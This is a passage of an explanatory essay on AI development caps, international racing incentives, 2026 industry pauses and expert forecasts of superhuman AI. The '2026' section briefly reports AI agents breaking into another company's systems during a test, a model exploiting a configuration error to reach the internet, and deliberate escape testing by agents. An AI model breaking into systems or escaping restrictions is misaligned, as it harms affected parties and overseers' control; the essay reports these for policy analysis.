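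Rivalry between states is harder to regulate. No authority stands above them, so each has to protect itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that this can drive them to race for AI even if none wants to dominate the others. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, argued more generally in 2015 that states that adopt technologies that make them richer and stronger tend to survive and expand, while states that refuse tend to lose influence or disappear. He called this "military–economic adaptationism". Competition therefore selects for powerful technology, whether or not it makes people better off. Japan's rulers, for example, kept most foreigners out for two centuries, until American warships forced them to open their ports in the 1850s. Japan then industrialised within a few decades.

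Human cloning doesn't contradict Dafoe's argument, because cloning doesn't make a state more powerful. Nuclear weapons fit the argument fairly well, since the strongest states kept theirs. But the selection he describes acts on many states over a long time. Today only the United States and China lead in AI, and two countries can bargain with each other.

Whether they would keep a bargain depends on what each could gain by cheating. Suppose that a government values a halt by both countries at 10, a race at 4, racing while the other halts at 8, and halting alone at 0. If it thinks the other country will halt with probability *p*, it should halt when

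10*p* > 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above two-thirds, so good inspections could be enough to sustain the agreement. But if racing alone is worth 12, the government does better by racing, however sure it is that the other side will comply. Inspections would then help only if they led to a penalty.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this seems to be an objection to America stopping alone, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. Amodei might well say no, because he also points to AI's benefits and believes companies can build it safely.

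If America stopped alone, it might hold back the best AI in the world only briefly. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, they would usually catch up within a year and could then go further. They might take longer if much of their progress comes from copying American advances.

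Falling costs would also make a halt harder to enforce over time. If training became four times cheaper each year, which is a conservative estimate, a $1 billion run would cost about $1 million after five years. Governments would then have to watch thousands of organisations instead of a handful. Costs would fall more slowly if the halt also covered chips and research into algorithms.

Inspectors can find a large data centre by its electricity use and count its chips. They would find it much harder to learn what the chips compute, or whether a small group of researchers has discovered a better algorithm. The 1972 convention against biological weapons provided for no routine inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop such weapons.

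In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) suggested that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do in banks. Anthropic has since let evaluators in, but thezvi writes that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Rival governments would probably be even more reluctant to let each other's inspectors see such secrets.

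### What happened in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its new safety policy no longer requires a pause when the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Competition thus weakened a safety commitment even at a company that had made caution part of its identity.

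In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The break-in did little economic damage, so the response to it is weak evidence of how governments would react to a catastrophe.

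Amodei published his first call to pace the frontier on 12 September. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would be valuable.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems, then repaired the weaknesses they found. OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in an earlier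 review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

In late September, the United States and China also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and agreed to hold talks, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help them build trust, but it doesn't let either country inspect the other's data centres. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but doesn't limit how capable a model may be.

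On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the text-prediction stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days earlier. No incident had forced the delay, so it is somewhat better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pause, which followed a security failure. But according to Diario TI, Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

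These events show that a leading company can stop its most important training at short notice and survive. They are much weaker evidence for a lasting cap. The companies stopped to make their systems safer and intended to continue, and none stopped because it thought AI was already capable enough. The leading developers also did not all stop at once, so nobody has tested whether rivals would trust one another to stay stopped.

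### What a lasting cap would require

To keep AI near the human level, a cap would have to apply in every country that could train a leading model, and the number of such countries would grow as costs fell.

If governments froze the computing power of the largest training run, AI could still advance through better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the run's effective compute would grow about 59,000-fold in ten years. At 1.5-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, it would grow about 58-fold. To prevent this, governments would have to tighten the limit repeatedly or restrict research as well.

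Amodei would rather block models that pass a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. This avoids the problem with algorithms, but it requires a reliable measure of capability. OpenAI suggests combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other tests. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's chief scientist also admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, according to Diario TI.

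A limit on each model might not be enough, because many human-level copies working together could far outperform human experts on some tasks. Regulators would then also have to limit how many copies can work together. That would be unpopular with companies that sell access to as many copies as customers will pay for.

Finally, the cap would have to survive changes of government, economic crises and wars. If it had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 21 percent chance of lasting 30 years:

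0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

A halt to AI development with a 1 percent chance of collapse each year would have about a 74 percent chance of lasting 30 years. If it collapsed after 15 years, it would only have delayed far-superhuman AI, and developers might by then have cheaper chips and better algorithms that would let them catch up quickly.

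## What forecasters expect

We don't know enough about the possible limits on AI to calculate how likely it is to become far more capable than humans, so researchers also ask informed people for their estimates. News reports on these forecasts often merge three questions: when AI will reach human level, whether it will then go far beyond it, and how fast it would do so.

### When AI reaches the human level

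The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In its April and May 2026 survey, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much as human labour. This standard is well above the typical person but below the best expert.

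In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. To find the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, we need the point where the conditional probability reaches

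0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5 percent

That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, or about 2057. The estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine-learning venues. It asks some of them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks others the same question about every occupation. AI Impacts published the newest results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before much of the progress since GPT-4. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the main dates.

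| Survey | Respondents | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* points out that these answers are inconsistent. An occupation is a complicated task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The last column should therefore never show the later date, but in 2024 its date was 56 years later. People may picture short, separate chores when they read "task" and a whole career when they read "occupation". AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both wordings in the 2023 survey. The result is a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

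### Whether it then goes far beyond

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also asked researchers to assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate how likely it is that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" will exist within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median answers from 282 respondents were 10 percent for two years and 60 percent for thirty.

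Researchers' answers about what would happen after AI matches people have changed little. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) found the same two medians, and in 2016 they were 10 and 50 percent. But between 2016 and 2023, as language models took off, the date by which researchers expected AI to match people at every task moved from 2061 to 2047.

The question defines vastly better machines as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a system that only equalled people but cost a thousandth as much would qualify. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has recently fallen five- to thirteenfold a year. At that rate, machines would become 25 to 169 times cheaper in two years, so 10 percent looks far too low. Respondents probably ignored the part about cost, or expected prices to fall much more slowly.

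The blogger Zvi goes further in *AI Impacts Survey*, arguing that by the time AI could do everything better than people, it would already be vastly better. That is plausible for speed and cost but less clear for the quality of the work, since a chemist could be better than every rival at every task by only a small margin.

An older poll had similar results. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report that the experts they surveyed in 2012 and 2013 expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. Most of the researchers in these surveys seem to think AI will probably far surpass people eventually, but not immediately. However, AI could be vastly better than the people in every profession and still not meet Google DeepMind's definition of ASI.

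### How fast

In 2023 AI Impacts asked another 299 researchers about the argument that AI-driven research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Twenty-nine percent thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 47 percent thought it unlikely to be, and the rest gave it about even odds.

Metaculus asks forecasters how many months will pass between the first general AI and the first superintelligence. They have generally expected months or a few years, a much shorter gap than AI Impacts' respondents expect. But Metaculus forecasters are self-selected, and neither group can learn how accurate it was until both kinds of system exist.

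The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also expects fast progress. Its main milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. CBS News reports in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that the group thinks superintelligence could emerge within 1 to 10 years.

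An automated coder would be a long way from AI far more capable than humans. A company might prefer AI to its engineers because AI writes code faster, but still need people to decide which experiments to run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) goes beyond coding and cites tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI completes AI research projects that take people months. It says full automation of such research within a few years deserves to be taken seriously.

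Headlines often report only the early end of a forecast. Croxton (2026) writes in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Someone who gives that a 5 percent chance could agree with that statement and still expect to wait twenty years.

### Scenarios in which progress slows

Two intergovernmental efforts describe slow progress in as much detail as fast progress. *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out four futures and treats all of them as plausible:

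- Progress stalls. AI in 2030 can still do many tasks that take people hours, but it remains unreliable and needs careful instructions.
- Progress slows. AI improves in small steps and becomes a more useful assistant.
- Progress continues. AI can complete professional projects that would take a person about a month, though people still guide it.
- Progress accelerates. AI matches or outperforms people in most or all cognitive abilities.

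According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, AI progress could slow or level off by 2030 if developers run short of inputs such as data or electricity. It could continue at its recent pace if they have enough of these inputs, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research. The first edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), called the path of AI "remarkably uncertain".

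Neither document gives probabilities, so the four scenarios aren't necessarily equally likely. The best models have improved a great deal since 2025, which rules out a stall at that year's level. A stall that began in 2027 would leave AI well above the level the OECD describes. The scenarios stop in 2030, and even the fastest only reaches roughly the point where the question of far-superhuman AI begins.

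### The forecasters' record

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have tended to underestimate AI progress. METR measures the longest software task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, and in spring 2026 the panel forecast what the record would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. Eighteen days later, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, which was already most of the increase expected by the end of the year.

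The median expert also thought AI would reach eight hours by 2030. If the 80 percent horizon doubled every 89 days, METR's January estimate for the 50 percent horizon, it would get there about four months after Mythos:

89 × log₂(8 / 3.1) ≈ 122 days

METR's tests have too few long tasks to confirm this reliably.

Progress in mathematics surprised the panel even more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That apparently happened in 2026. The forecast wasn't wrong, since 60 percent means more likely than not, but people who foresaw this would have put the chance much higher.

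The institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, and it links this finding to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This is a good reason to move the panel's 2050 date earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. AI has improved fastest on tasks that a computer can check, and AGI as the panel defines it must also do well in every other desk job.

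*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario had AI scoring 85 percent on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best score at that point was about 75 percent. The group itself judged that most of the scenario's predictions without numbers were roughly on schedule.

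The scenario was published in April 2025 and has superintelligence arriving at the end of 2027, 32 months later. At 65 percent of that pace, superintelligence would take 49 months, until about May 2029. A delay of a year and a half is small compared with the decades between this group's forecast and the median expert's. But the grades cover only the first few months of the scenario, when AI was still improving in familiar ways, so they can't test its later claim that AI-run research would set off an intelligence explosion.

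### Who answers, and what they answer

Different groups' forecasts on the same question can differ by more than a decade. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, most of them early in their AI careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, which used the same definition, gave even odds of such machines by 2042.

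AI Impacts chose which researchers to survey by their publications, so nobody could volunteer, but only 15 percent of those it contacted in 2023 answered, and 10 percent in 2024. A reader of an AI Impacts forum post suspected that researchers who worry less about AI were also less likely to open the survey. Portfolio reports that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because they publish less than they used to. These people may know more about the newest systems, but they also have money and careers at stake in rapid progress.

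Definitions matter at least as much. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22 percent said AGI already exists, and a few said superintelligence does too. The poll is too small to reveal much about the field, but someone who thinks AGI is already here and someone who expects it in 2050 may largely agree about what today's AI can do.

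The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panelists when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. An expert who expects colleagues to keep raising their standard for AGI should therefore give a later date than for the arrival of AGI itself.

A similar question caused a misreading in 2025. Panelists forecast what share of them would eventually judge that progress to 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid, with no separate option for a stall. The average for "rapid" was 23 percent. *Introducing LEAP* presented this as the chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after readers objected. That average could mean a 23 percent chance that everyone votes "rapid", but it could also mean near-certainty that progress will be moderate and that 23 percent of panelists will call it rapid.

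Medians also hide how much people disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

### The chance that AI never gets far ahead

None of these surveys included a question about the probability that AI never becomes far more capable than people. The closest is AI Impacts' question about the thirty years after human-level AI. The remaining 40 percent isn't an estimate of "never", because it includes futures in which AI gets far ahead more than thirty years after reaching human level. It also leaves out futures in which AI stalls below that level, since the question is conditional on AI reaching it.

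It is tempting to multiply the panel's 80 percent chance of AGI this century by AI Impacts' 60 percent:

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

But 48 percent isn't the chance of far-superhuman AI. The two figures come from different people who defined human-level AI differently, and one figure counts AI that is only much cheaper. Also, if AGI arrived in 2099, thirty years later would be 2129.

The surveys also largely exclude the possibility that people will halt AI development. AI Impacts asks researchers to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who expected a worldwide ban in 2030 could still answer that machines would be able to do every task by 2042.

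It would be better to ask forecasters how likely it is that, by a given date, no AI will outperform large groups of experts on nearly all tasks. Researchers could then ask how much of that probability comes from a ceiling on AI capability, a stall in progress, lasting gaps in what AI can do, or a deliberate halt. Forecasters would have few similar questions to practise on, because their track records come from predicting elections, prices and benchmark scores, which are known within months or a few years.
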